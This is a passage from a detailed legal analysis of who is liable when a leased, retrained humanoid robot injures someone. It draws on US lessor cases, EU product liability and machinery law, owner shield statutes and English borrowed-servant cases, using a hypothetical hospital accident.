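In Cintrone, the judges disagreed about how long a lessor's responsibility lasts. The majority held that Hertz had promised a fit truck for the whole lease and should bear the risk even of wear that no reasonable inspection could reveal. Justice Proctor would have held the lessor liable only for defects that existed when the client took possession, but because Hertz serviced the trucks at its garage every evening, he treated each working day as a new lease. Justice Hall, in dissent, would have limited strict liability to defects present at the start of each rental and required proof of negligence for anything that went wrong later. He thought the majority had made rental companies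 "practically an insuror".

In later decisions, courts have mostly asked whether the defect existed at the start of the lease. Ausness, a law professor who reviewed the subject in 1987, likewise argued for a negligence standard when a defect arises in the client's hands. In Francioni, the client had fitted a second-hand axle to the truck about a week before the crash. The driver testified that the truck had steered badly even before this repair, and the court held that a jury could infer the defect was present at delivery. If the warehouse's training made the robot dangerous, the owner could still be responsible even if the hospital later adjusted it.

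The closest authority for training residue is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Kemp v. Miller* (1990). Mary Kemp rented a Ford from Budget in Milwaukee. Her sister was driving when they heard a bang and lost control of the car. A steering rod had broken, but the engineers disagreed about whether it broke before the crash or during it. Budget argued that, like a dealer in used goods, it should not be strictly liable for defects that arose after manufacture.

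The judges rejected the comparison with used-goods dealers. A dealer rarely knows what happened to a product under its previous owner, whereas a rental company knows its products' history and can inspect and repair them. A rental company is therefore strictly liable for defects that exist when a product leaves its possession, even if they arose after the product left the manufacturer.

The robot's owner could object that the warehouse, not the owner, controlled the robot when the habit developed. This probably would not help, because the robot came back, and the owner then sent it to the hospital with the training still in its weights. Applied to the robot, the two timing rules would probably give these results:

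| Where the dangerous behaviour came from | If the defect must exist when the hospital's lease begins | If the owner's promise lasts for the whole lease |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's original model | Maker and owner liable | Maker and owner liable |
| The warehouse's training, which the owner kept | Owner liable, maker probably not | Owner liable, maker probably not |
| The hospital's own training | Owner probably not liable | Owner perhaps liable, but could call the training misuse |
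| An update from the maker during the hospital's lease | Unclear | Owner probably liable, maker perhaps |

Everything below the first row is inference, since the lessor cases did not involve trained models or software updates. A court could extend Justice Proctor's idea of a daily lease to updates by treating each one as a new supply of the robot and asking whether the robot was defective when the update finished. A subscription provider that connects to a robot every night to check it and install software is in much the same position as Hertz was when the trucks came in for fuel.

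Wisconsin now has a product liability statute, so anyone relying on Kemp there would need to check how the statute treats lessors. The State Bar of Wisconsin describes the statute as drawing on both Restatements in design-defect cases.

### Whether leftover training is a defect

The owner's best argument comes from Cintrone itself, where the majority said that if a driver takes a bend too fast and hits a pole, the failure is the driver's, not the truck's. A robot that swings a crate too fast might likewise look like a sound machine operated badly. The robot had also worked well in the warehouse.

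The comparison fails because the robot's own model set the speed, not anyone at the hospital. The owner supplied both the model and the robot, so the owner has a harder time separating the driver from the vehicle. The owner's argument would be much stronger if hospital staff had been steering the robot by remote control. It would also be stronger if the hospital had ignored clear instructions to set a low speed limit.

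The newer Restatement recognises three kinds of defect, and the visitor could try to prove any of them:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. This would fit an owner that meant to reset the robot but missed a file. It fits the example less well, because the owner kept the training on purpose.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A low speed limit in the controller would have cost the owner very little.
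- A warning defect exists when the supplier omits instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk. The owner did not tell the hospital that the robot had learned to pass crates quickly. A warning to the visitor would have been of little use, but a warning to the hospital could have led it to lower the speed limit.

The design claim looks strongest, because the crate training was a deliberate feature that suited the warehouse but not the hospital. In states that still follow section 402A, the test is whether the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. A court could reasonably find that it was, because hospitals do not expect a supply robot to handle heavy objects at warehouse speed around visitors.

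### Whether software counts

The Restatement (Third) defines products mainly as tangible things, but it lets courts include other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have usually refused to impose strict liability for the ideas in a book, but some have treated aeronautical charts as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed.

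An injured visitor who sues the owner may not need to settle whether model weights are a product. The owner leased out a physical robot, and the weights are part of what makes it move, just as braking software is part of a car. A court would probably judge the robot as a whole. A model developer that runs the model on its own server and never supplies a machine has a better argument that it provides a service, which strict liability normally does not cover.

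### The maker's defence of substantial change

Under section 402A, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change" in the condition in which it was sold. The maker would argue that the warehouse changed the robot substantially. Only a small fraction of the weights may have changed, but the size of a change in a file is a poor measure of its effect. A court would do better to ask whether the change created the danger, as it did in the example.

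This defence is weaker for a maker that sells its robots as trainable. Two New York decisions show where the line might fall. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), the state's highest court held that the maker of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable for defective design after the buyer had cut a hole in the safety gate. But in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about foreseeable modifications. A robot maker that invites clients to fine-tune its model can foresee that they will. The visitor could argue that the maker should have warned owners to test a retrained robot before moving it to a new kind of site, or should have built in a speed limit that training could not affect.

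Under Kemp, a supplier can recover its losses from the maker if the supplier neither created nor assumed the risk. That would help an owner whose robot had a fault in the maker's original model, but not an owner that chose to keep a client's training. Good records would make such a claim easier. In Kemp, Budget's evidence that it had maintained the car properly allowed the judges to infer that any defect came from the factory. A log showing that the owner had restored the maker's exact files before each lease could support the same inference for a robot.

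### Negligence by the owner

A visitor who cannot use strict liability can still show that the owner was careless. Under the older Restatement rules, as Kemp summarises them, a lessor is liable if it knew or had reason to know that the product was likely to be dangerous for its intended use, or if it did not take reasonable care to make the product safe or to disclose its actual condition.

The visitor's case under these rules is strong, because the owner knowingly sent a retrained robot to the hospital without a test or a warning. The case would be weaker if the warehouse had retrained the robot secretly, because it would then depend on whether a reasonable owner would have compared the model files when the robot came back. Robot lessors have no common inspection standard, so each side would probably call experts on what careful owners do.

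Negligent entrustment is a separate claim. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second), a supplier is liable if it hands equipment to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously, for example because of youth or inexperience. An ordinary lessor is not liable for everything its client does. *Torts* (Nolan, 1969) discusses a case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that section 390 did not apply and that Avis was not liable when a client's conduct injured a passenger in a rented truck.

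The claim does not fit the hospital, since nothing suggested that its staff would misuse the robot. It would fit an owner that rented a humanoid to an event company after learning that the company's staff had switched off speed limits at earlier shows. A car rental company can ask for a driving licence, but robot operators in China need no licence, so a court there would have to look at other evidence of competence, such as whether the owner had trained the client's staff or watched them run the robot.

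### Laws that protect the owners of cars, aircraft and boats

Some states used to make rental companies pay for their customers' bad driving, even when the car was sound. The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, ended this for companies in the business of renting or leasing motor vehicles, unless the company itself was negligent or committed a crime. States can still require insurance. Other lawmakers have protected owners in different ways. The boat law in the table is the 1993 statute as quoted in a Florida District Court of Appeal (1995) decision.

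| Law | Whom it protects | When the owner can still be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Graves Amendment, US | Businesses that rent or lease out motor vehicles | If the business was negligent or committed a crime |
| 49 USC 44112, US | Aircraft owners and lenders, and lessors on leases of at least 30 days | If they had actual possession or operational control of the aircraft |
| Article 1209 of the Civil Code, China | Owners of motor vehicles that someone else is renting or borrowing | If the owner was at fault, for a matching share of the loss |
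| Boat rental statute, Florida | Boat rental businesses that have met certain duties | If they have not, for example by knowingly renting out an unseaworthy boat |

These laws would give different results if lawmakers extended them to robots. A robot version of the Graves Amendment would not protect the owner in the example, because the owner was probably negligent. A robot version of Article 1209 would make the hospital pay as the user, and the owner pay in proportion to its fault. China's Supreme People's Court considers an owner at fault if it knew or should have known of a defect that contributed to the accident, and the crate training fits that description well.

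A robot law copied from the aircraft law might protect the owner completely, since the hospital had the robot and was running it. The aircraft law has no express exception for an owner's negligence, although courts have disagreed about how far it overrides state law. In Vreeland v. Ferrer (2011), the Supreme Court of Florida allowed a claim over a passenger's death because the statute then referred only to harm "on land or water". Congress removed those words in 2018. An owner that supervised the robot remotely might still have "operational control" and lose the protection.

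Robot owners need less protection from liability than car rental companies did, because in most states a lessor is not liable merely for owning equipment that a client uses carelessly. Florida is the main exception. Under its dangerous instrumentality doctrine, the owner of certain machines is liable for the negligence of anyone it allows to use them. In Newton v. Caterpillar Financial Services (2018), the Supreme Court of Florida applied the doctrine to a construction loader that a finance company had leased out, so even a company that only finances a machine can be liable there for an operator's mistake. No court seems to have decided whether a humanoid robot is a dangerous instrumentality, but a robot that carries heavy loads near the public could qualify.

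Supporters of a shield can point to that risk. The owner of a robot on bare hire cannot supervise the client's staff, so making the owner pay for their mistakes would do little to prevent accidents. Justice Hall warned in Cintrone that heavy liability could harm a useful rental industry. A small robot lessor could go out of business after one serious injury. The client knows its building and can insure against accidents there.

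The case against broadly shielding owners from liability is stronger, mainly because a robot can carry training residue from one client to the next. The owner is often the only business that sees the robot between clients, and it decides whether to reset the machine. A shield like the aircraft law would remove much of the owner's financial reason to reset it. Aircraft leasing also has compulsory maintenance records and certified inspections, which robot leasing lacks. A person injured by a rented car can usually collect something even if the rental company owes nothing, because drivers generally have to carry insurance, but a robot's client may have no insurance and few assets.

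A narrower law could combine the Graves Amendment with Florida's boat statute. It would protect owners from claims over the client's mistakes in running a robot, but only if the client had insurance and the owner had both recorded what training remained in the robot and tested the robot for the next client's work. To qualify, the owner in the example would have had to watch the robot carry a crate past a person.

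## When changing a robot makes someone its legal manufacturer

American courts treat a commercial lessor roughly like a seller. European Union law starts with the manufacturer, but also treats some people who later change a product as manufacturers. A warehouse or rental company that changes a robot could therefore owe an injured visitor the same compensation as the company that built it.

Two European Union laws determine when changing a robot makes someone its legal manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, covers products that a business first supplies on or after 9 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains safety rules for machines and applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The wording of both laws is settled, but as of early December 2026 no court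 has ruled under either, so how they apply to retrained robots is inference.

### Software that keeps learning

Under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, it was uncertain whether software was a product. Its replacement, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, make this explicit. A model developer that never supplies a machine would therefore struggle to argue under the directive that it only provides a service, though it might argue this in an American court.

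Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is an exception. If a maker builds a model supplied this way into its robot, the maker is liable for the model's defects, but the developer is not.

A court deciding whether a robot is defective must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after it was supplied. According to a recital, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. That fits a robot that learns from its own attempts better than one that users deliberately teach to move fast. But the same recital also refers to a legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, which would support the hospital visitor's argument for a speed limit that training cannot override.

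### Who is liable, and in what order

The directive has a fixed order of liable businesses:

1. The manufacturer of the robot is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the model, if the robot's maker built it in or agreed to its use.
2. If that manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable as well.
3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, a company that handled storage, packing or dispatch can be liable.
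4. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a business from the earlier steps in the EU, the injured person asks the distributor for a name, and the distributor fails to give one within a month. Naming its own supplier is enough.

Anyone who substantially modifies the robot outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer in step 1.

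If several businesses are liable, the visitor can claim the whole $200,000 from any of them. A manufacturer cannot reduce that amount by showing that the hospital also made a mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the money from others under national law.

Neither a contract nor a cap in national law can limit the visitor's compensation, but the businesses may divide the cost among themselves by contract. For example, the directive expressly allows a robot maker to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose model it uses. The maker would then bear the whole $200,000 if that model caused the injury.

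The hospital is not in this order if it only uses the robot. The visitor would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence, and the directive still allows such claims.

### Whether a lessor counts as a distributor

The directive's definitions do not mention leasing. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available on the market. Making a product available includes "any supply" for use in the course of business, paid or free, so leasing a robot to a hospital seems to qualify. Leasing out a used robot seems to count too, because the directive treats the first supply as only one of the supplies a product may go through. The owner could argue, less convincingly, that the supply chain ended when it bought the robot.

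Most owners would face little liability as distributors. If the visitor asked on 1 March who made the robot, an owner with ordinary purchase records could name the maker by 1 April and would then owe nothing as a distributor. In most American states, the same owner would be strictly liable for a defect that existed when the lease began.

The owner's position changes if it has another role as well:

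| The owner's relationship to the robot | Role under the directive | Liable without proof of carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| Built it, or puts its own brand on it | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Bought it directly from a maker outside the EU | Importer | Yes, alongside the maker |
| Bought it from an EU maker or importer and leases it unchanged | Probably a distributor | Only if it cannot name a supplier in time |
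| Substantially modified it outside the maker's control, then leased it | Manufacturer | Yes, unless the fault was in a part it did not affect |

Some rental companies may be surprised to find themselves liable as importers. An EU company that bought service robots directly from Chinese makers, as Autobot does in Norway, would be liable for a fault in the original model even if it had never changed the software.

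The Machinery Regulation also bars distributors from supplying a machine that they have reason to believe breaks the safety requirements. If the owner counts as a distributor, this rule fits the example well, because the owner knew about the crate training and where the robot was going next. For ten years, distributors must also be able to tell the authorities which businesses in the supply chain they bought from and sold to. Ordinary clients are not part of that chain, so these records would not list everyone who has used the robot.

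### What makes a modification substantial

The liability directive takes its threshold from safety law where it can. If the safety rules for a product define a substantial modification, that definition applies. For most working robots it will be the one in the Machinery Regulation, which has four conditions:

- someone changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after its first supply or use;
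- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change;
- the change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- as a result, the machine needs either guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The last condition could decide the hospital case. If the hospital could have made the robot safe by lowering a setting in its existing speed controller, the robot needed no new protective device, and the warehouse's training was probably not a substantial modification, however dangerous it was. If the robot instead needed a new sensor to slow it down near people, and a technician had to connect that sensor to the safety controller, the training probably was a substantial modification. It might also have been one if swinging a heavy crate that fast could make the humanoid fall over.

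Oddly, this means that the easier a danger is to prevent, the less likely the person who created it is to become a manufacturer.

If a product's safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, the liability directive applies its own test. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. A modification can meet this test even if the robot needs no new guard. Teaching a robot to pass crates much faster would probably qualify, unless the manufacturer's assessment had covered it.

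The directive's own test may apply to robots for only 42 days, from 9 December 2026 to 19 January 2027. The old Machinery Directive, which remains in force until the end of that period, does not define a substantial modification. If national safety rules also set no threshold, a client's retraining of a new robot during those days would come under the directive's broader test. From 20 January, the same retraining would come under the narrower test.

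Whoever makes a substantial modification also takes on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. These include preparing technical documents, assessing whether the machine meets the safety requirements, declaring that it does, and keeping the papers for at least ten years. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt, but businesses are not. A warehouse could retrain a robot in an afternoon but need much longer to complete the paperwork. A regulator could act against the warehouse even if nobody had been hurt.

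The threshold is lower for importers and distributors. They become manufacturers under the Machinery Regulation if they modify a machine in a way that means its compliance "might be affected". The modification need not make new guards necessary, and there is no express exception for changes the maker foresaw. An owner in either role that merged the warehouse's adapter into the robot's weights could therefore take on a manufacturer's safety duties, while a client doing the same thing would not. This lower threshold probably doesn't apply to compensation claims, because the liability directive incorporates only the safety rules on "substantial" modifications.

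### What the maker foresaw

A maker that sells a trainable robot expects clients to train it, but that may not mean the maker has foreseen every behavior they might teach it.

On a broad reading, the maker foresees any training done through its own tool, so a client that uses the tool never becomes a manufacturer. On a narrower reading, the maker has foreseen only the risks it assessed. Suppose it assessed loads of up to 10 kilograms moving at up to one metre a second near people, and the warehouse then trained the robot to move crates at two metres a second. The maker foresaw the training but not the speed. The liability directive's reference to the "initial risk assessment" supports the narrower reading under that directive. The Machinery Regulation refers only to changes "foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", which is more open to dispute.

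The maker can influence who counts as a manufacturer by how it writes the assessment. If it says that clients may train the robot for any task, almost nothing they do will count as unforeseen, and the maker will remain the only manufacturer. If it approves only a few tasks, clients that train the robot for others may become manufacturers, which could make the robot hard to lease.

The definition of machinery also fits a general-purpose robot poorly, because it refers to parts joined together "for a specific application". A maker might argue that its humanoid was only partly completed machinery until a client assigned it a task. That argument probably fails for a robot that already works when it arrives, since the regulation reserves that category for equipment that goes into other machines.

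The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that experts were still writing an official guide to the regulation in April 2026, with one subgroup working on AI. The guide may eventually help, but the Commission confirmed that it will not be binding.

### What the maker controls

Under the liability directive, a client does not become a manufacturer if its modification was within the original manufacturer's control, which includes modifications the manufacturer authorised or consented to. Liability then falls on the original manufacturer instead of the client, and the manufacturer loses its usual defence that the defect arose after it supplied the product.

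According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component or service merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. By analogy, a manufacturer would not consent to retraining merely by leaving a port through which clients can load new weights, but it probably would if its contract invited them to train the robot with the manufacturer's own software.

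The published American leases would therefore give different results if they applied in Europe. Training that Standard Bots' lease allows would probably be within that company's control. A change to Spot would probably be outside Boston Dynamics' control unless the company had approved that change.

Under the definition, a manufacturer also has control if it is able to supply software updates, and this part is harder to interpret. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that can update its robots over the network controls everything in them, so no client could modify a connected robot outside the manufacturer's control. The rule about modifiers would then hardly ever apply to modern robots. A court would more likely ask who supplied or approved the change that caused the harm, which is how the recitals approach defective software. But a visitor suing a wealthy manufacturer and a small rental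 company has good reason to argue for the literal reading.

Makers may respond by banning training altogether. This would not protect them completely, because a court must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the robot, including some misuse. If clients predictably ignore the ban, the visitor can still argue that the original design was unsafe.

### Four changes to one robot

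The table applies both tests to four kinds of change, with the speed limit divided into two cases.

| Change | Machinery Regulation | Liability directive's own test | Who probably answers as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new instruction | Not a modification | Not a modification | The maker |
| A higher speed limit, within the maker's range | Planned, so not substantial | Foreseen, so not substantial | The maker |
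| A speed limit above the maker's maximum | Substantial if the robot then needs new protective devices | Probably substantial | Whoever bypassed the maximum |
| An adapter trained through the maker's tool | Probably foreseen | Foreseen if the risk assessment covered it | The maker |
| Merged weights that the owner keeps, trained without the maker's consent | Depends on what would make the robot safe | Probably substantial | The owner or the warehouse |

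Telling the robot to carry a crate to a ward is ordinary use. If the robot does this dangerously, the visitor's claim is that it was unsafe for a foreseeable task. The answer could change if engineers later used the saved instructions to train the planning model, since that would alter the product.

A supervisor who raises the speed limit within the permitted range is using a setting the maker provided, and the maker should have assessed the whole range. The supervisor may still have been careless. Bypassing the maximum is a much clearer case of modification, especially if the robot then needs a fence or sensor it did not need before.

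For the adapter, the maker's foresight and control both suggest that it is still the legal manufacturer. Even if a court decided that the crate training went beyond the risk assessment and was substantial, the maker had consented to training through its tool, so a claim under the liability directive would still be against the maker. Safety law could give a different answer, because the Machinery Regulation makes an exception for changes that the maker foresaw or planned, but not for other changes within its control. The warehouse might therefore have to certify the retrained robot without being liable to the visitor as its manufacturer.

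A maker could limit its liability by building a maximum speed into the training tool or by checking each adapter before it runs. If the tool accepts any recording, the client can teach the robot anything, and the maker remains answerable for much of the result.

### When one company modifies and another supplies

The merged weights are the hardest case because the warehouse trained the robot and the owner leased it to the hospital. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and "thereafter" supplies it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer. The directive does not clearly cover a case where one company modifies the product and another supplies it.

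The warehouse would argue that it only returned a leased robot, which is not a commercial supply. The visitor could reasonably reply that a substantially modified product counts as a new product, so the warehouse arguably put it into service when it began to use it. A recital supports this by treating a product modified through software as supplied, or put into service, when it is modified. On that reading, the warehouse could owe compensation to a visitor in a building where it had never operated.

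The visitor could also argue that the warehouse's adapter is itself a product. Software is a product under the directive, whose definition of a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use. The visitor would then not need to prove that the training substantially modified the robot. No court has tested this argument, and the warehouse would reply that the adapter was safe in the only place the warehouse had used it.

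If both arguments failed, neither the warehouse, which only modified the robot, nor the owner, which only supplied it, would count as its manufacturer. The maker might also avoid liability because the change was outside its control, which would leave the visitor with negligence claims. A court would probably try to avoid this result, and the owner's work on the robot may make that easier. If the owner merged the adapter into the weights, or compressed the retrained model for the next lease, then the owner also changed the product. The case for treating it as a manufacturer is much weaker if it left the files alone.

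Faster crate handling may have needed no extra protection in a warehouse closed to the public, but the same model weights needed it in a hospital corridor. If a court judges the risk only at the time and place of training, the warehouse may have made no substantial modification. The later lease to the hospital increased the danger, but leasing a robot doesn't modify it. It would make more sense to judge the training against the uses the warehouse could reasonably expect, including later leases if it knew that the owner rents the same robots to other kinds of business.

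A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. If the robot had dropped the crate because a factory-made wrist joint snapped, this defence would protect whoever had trained the model. The defence is much harder to use when the fault is in the model, because training a robot on one task can change how it does others.

Keeping the training in a separate adapter helps because an expert could then switch the adapter off, repeat the situation and see whether the original model makes the same dangerous movement. If it does, the training probably wasn't to blame. If someone has merged the adapter into the model's weights and nobody kept the original, the comparison is impossible, and the modifier has the burden of proof.

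### Old rules and new rules in one fleet

The old directive continues to apply to products first supplied before 9 December 2026. As originally published, the new directive applied only to products supplied after 9 December, so neither law covered products supplied on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by making the new directive apply to products supplied after 8 December.

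Suppose an owner bought 12 humanoids in November 2026 and eight more of the same model, running the same software, in January 2027. If one of the first 12 injures a visitor, the old directive applies, and it has no rule that turns a modifier into a manufacturer. The new directive, which does have such a rule, applies to the eight bought later. The owner therefore needs to know when each robot was first supplied in the EU. This is normally the date the maker or importer sold it, but if the maker leases the robot out itself, it is probably the start of the first lease.

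The directive normally ends the right to compensation ten years after a product is first supplied. A second lease or a smaller update does not restart that period, but supplying the robot after a substantial modification does. If a robot first supplied in January 2027 was substantially modified and leased out again in March 2031, claims over the modified robot could continue until March 2041 instead of January 2037.

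The article on dates does not specify whether a modification brings an older robot under the new directive. The recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, so a robot from 2025 could come under the new rules if someone substantially retrained it in 2027. For a robot that learns continuously, the relevant date is when the modification occurs. If a shared fleet model changes slightly every night, it may be impossible to tell on which night the changes became substantial.

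Liability also depends on national law, because a directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. If a country misses the deadline, its judges would have to apply existing law, interpreting it to fit the directive as far as possible. Countries may also restrict the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, so a maker might be liable for an unforeseeable learned behaviour in one country but not in another. The Machinery Regulation applies directly, without national legislation.

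### The AI omnibus

In July 2026 the EU changed how its AI rules apply to machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Before this change, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly to some AI in machinery. Now the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the national governments. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports that members approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

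The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* that the Commission had begun the process. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, will have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two, so the Commission would need to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

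The omnibus does not change the definition of a substantial modification or the rules that make a modifier a manufacturer. However, the list of AI Act provisions the Commission must carry over omits Articles 25 and 26, which cover responsibilities along the AI supply chain and the duties of businesses that use high-risk systems. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a client that leases a robot may have fewer AI-specific duties than the AI Act would have given it.

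The new requirements may not cover the crate training. They will apply only to high-risk systems, which broadly means AI that affects safety in products that need an outside assessment. For machinery, that includes systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that manufacturers are unsure what this category covers. Google DeepMind's planning model, which can trigger a stop when someone comes too close, might belong in it if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. A model that only moves crates probably would not, even though its training could lead the robot to injure someone.

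Manufacturers' main argument for the change was that two sets of rules would overlap. An earlier *Joint industry position* also objected that assessment procedures can affect how companies design their software, and that cybersecurity standards due in late 2026 would leave too little time to adapt. ETUC strongly opposed industry's request to postpone outside assessments of machinery that uses AI, and said the existing categories were clear enough.

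The unions also opposed moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. They fear that the Commission will weaken the protections as it transfers them, and argue that technical standards cannot replace missing legal duties. The unions represent the hospital's staff, but visitors have the same interest in a safe robot. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious.

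The transfer alone has caused less delay than ETUC implies when it calls the period until August 2028 a two-year limbo. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other products to the same date, a year later than originally planned. If the Commission issues equivalent rules for machinery by its deadline, they will have been delayed no longer than the rules for those products. The greater danger is that the new rules will be late or weaker.

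EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general safety requirements still apply in full, although standards for AI in machinery are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers may use suitable AI Act standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology as well. An owner that becomes a manufacturer by keeping a client's training would have to make such an assessment itself, probably without the original maker's design files.

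## Who controls the robot at the client's site

A robot with no defects can still hurt someone if its operator is careless. The injured person then has to work out which business answers for the operator. This can be hard when the robot is hired with an operator, because the operator works for the owner but spends the day at the client's site and takes requests from the client's staff.

### The hired crane

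English judges dealt with the same problem in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946). Liverpool's port authority hired out a mobile crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load ships. The driver handled the crane carelessly and injured McFarlane, a cargo checker employed by another company. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The judges had to decide whether the port authority or the stevedores counted as the driver's employer at the time of the accident.

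The stevedores told the driver what to lift but had no power to tell him how to work the controls. The port authority paid him, and only it could dismiss him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the port authority liable.

Under the test in that case, an employer that lends out a worker stays responsible unless it meets the heavy burden of proving that the hirer had authority over how the worker did the thing that caused the harm. It doesn't matter whether anyone used that authority on the day.

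The port authority had tried to settle the matter in its hire terms. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith (Liverpool), Ltd* (1945), these included the clause "the drivers so provided shall be the servants of the applicants", meaning the stevedores. The clause did not protect the authority against McFarlane's claim. Under the rule given in Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, a contract between the hirer and the employer cannot affect liability to the injured person.

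The contract can still determine which business bears the cost. English courts have reached different results on a standard plant-hire clause that makes the hirer responsible for the driver's mistakes. In Phillips v Hyland (reproduced by BAILII), a hired digger driver ran into the hirer's buildings in August 1980. The driver accepted that the hirer would tell him what was wanted and that doing it properly was up to him. The clause would have left the hirer with no remedy for the damage, and the Court of Appeal refused to enforce it. In Thompson v Lohan, the court enforced the same clause after a hired driver killed a man, because the man's widow kept her claim and the clause only moved the cost from one business to the other.

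The crane case fits a one-day robot show well. A shop that hires a humanoid for its opening chooses the routine and the time, but the rental company's operator decides whether the crowd is far enough away for the robot to kick. If the operator misjudges the distance, the rental company would normally be liable.

### When the client becomes responsible for the operator

Later English cases show how much control a client must have before it takes on that responsibility. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure Ltd & Ors* (2006), a doorman from a security company punched a man outside a nightclub and left him with permanent brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the club liable because its manager gave the doormen orders as if they were her own staff, and the head doorman did almost nothing without her instructions.

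The judges in Hawley also discussed Viasystems, a case from the previous year in which two employers were liable for the same worker. A fitter's mate had crawled through air-conditioning ducts and broken a sprinkler, which flooded a factory. He worked for a labour supplier, but a supervisor for the ducting contractor was directing the job alongside the supplier's fitter, and either of them could have stopped him.

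In *JD Wetherspoon Plc v Stephenus Bernadus Burger* (2025), the High Court held that a pub chain was not liable after two door supervisors from a security company restrained Burger so violently that they dislocated his hip. The chain specified the supervisors' dress, required them to log incidents and could ask for one to be replaced, but the judge considered these ordinary terms for buying a specialist service. The head doorman decided where his team stood and did not need the pub's permission to turn a customer away.

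That judge started from the contract, which gave the security company sole control of its staff. This seems to conflict with the crane case, but in the pub, people worked the way the contract described. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in June in *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd* (2026). Hill Dickinson's *Vicarious liability* summarises the principle that a client is not normally liable for a contractor's employee unless it has accepted an effective and substantial degree of control over that person.

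Burger won £71,308.67 at the first trial but lost it on appeal. According to Solicitors Journal's *Burger v Risk Solutions*, the security company no longer existed and had no insurance, so he received nothing. Someone injured by a robot leased from a small company could easily end up in the same position.

A long posting can move responsibility to the client even if the worker's formal employer never changes. *Sutton and East Surrey Water plc v Monarch Chemicals Ltd* (Lowery, 2026) describes a lorry driver who was employed by a haulage company but had worked at a chemical supplier's depot for five years. The supplier trained him, gave him his overalls and set his schedule. At a water treatment plant, he pumped bleach into tanks that already contained ferric sulphate, creating a cloud of chlorine gas. The supplier settled the water company's claim for about £5.6 million and then sought a contribution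 from the haulage company. The judge refused because the driver had become part of the supplier's organisation.

Applied to robots, the English cases suggest the following:

| Arrangement | Closest case | Who probably answers for a careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's operator runs the robot at a one-day show | Mersey Docks | Owner |
| A company runs robots at the client's site to the client's published standards | Burger | That company |
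| An agency's operator works under both an agency supervisor and a hospital supervisor | Viasystems | Both |
| The client's manager directs the operator's every move | Hawley | Client |
| The operator spends years at a hospital, which provides the training and the schedule | Sutton | Hospital |

American courts apply a similar "borrowed servant" doctrine, although states weigh the factors differently.

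### Aircraft leases that name who is in control

The parties can use the lease to settle who is in control before anything goes wrong. American aviation rules require this for large aircraft, partly because some companies without a charter licence disguise charter flights as leases. A customer with such a lease may be legally responsible for the flight without realising it.

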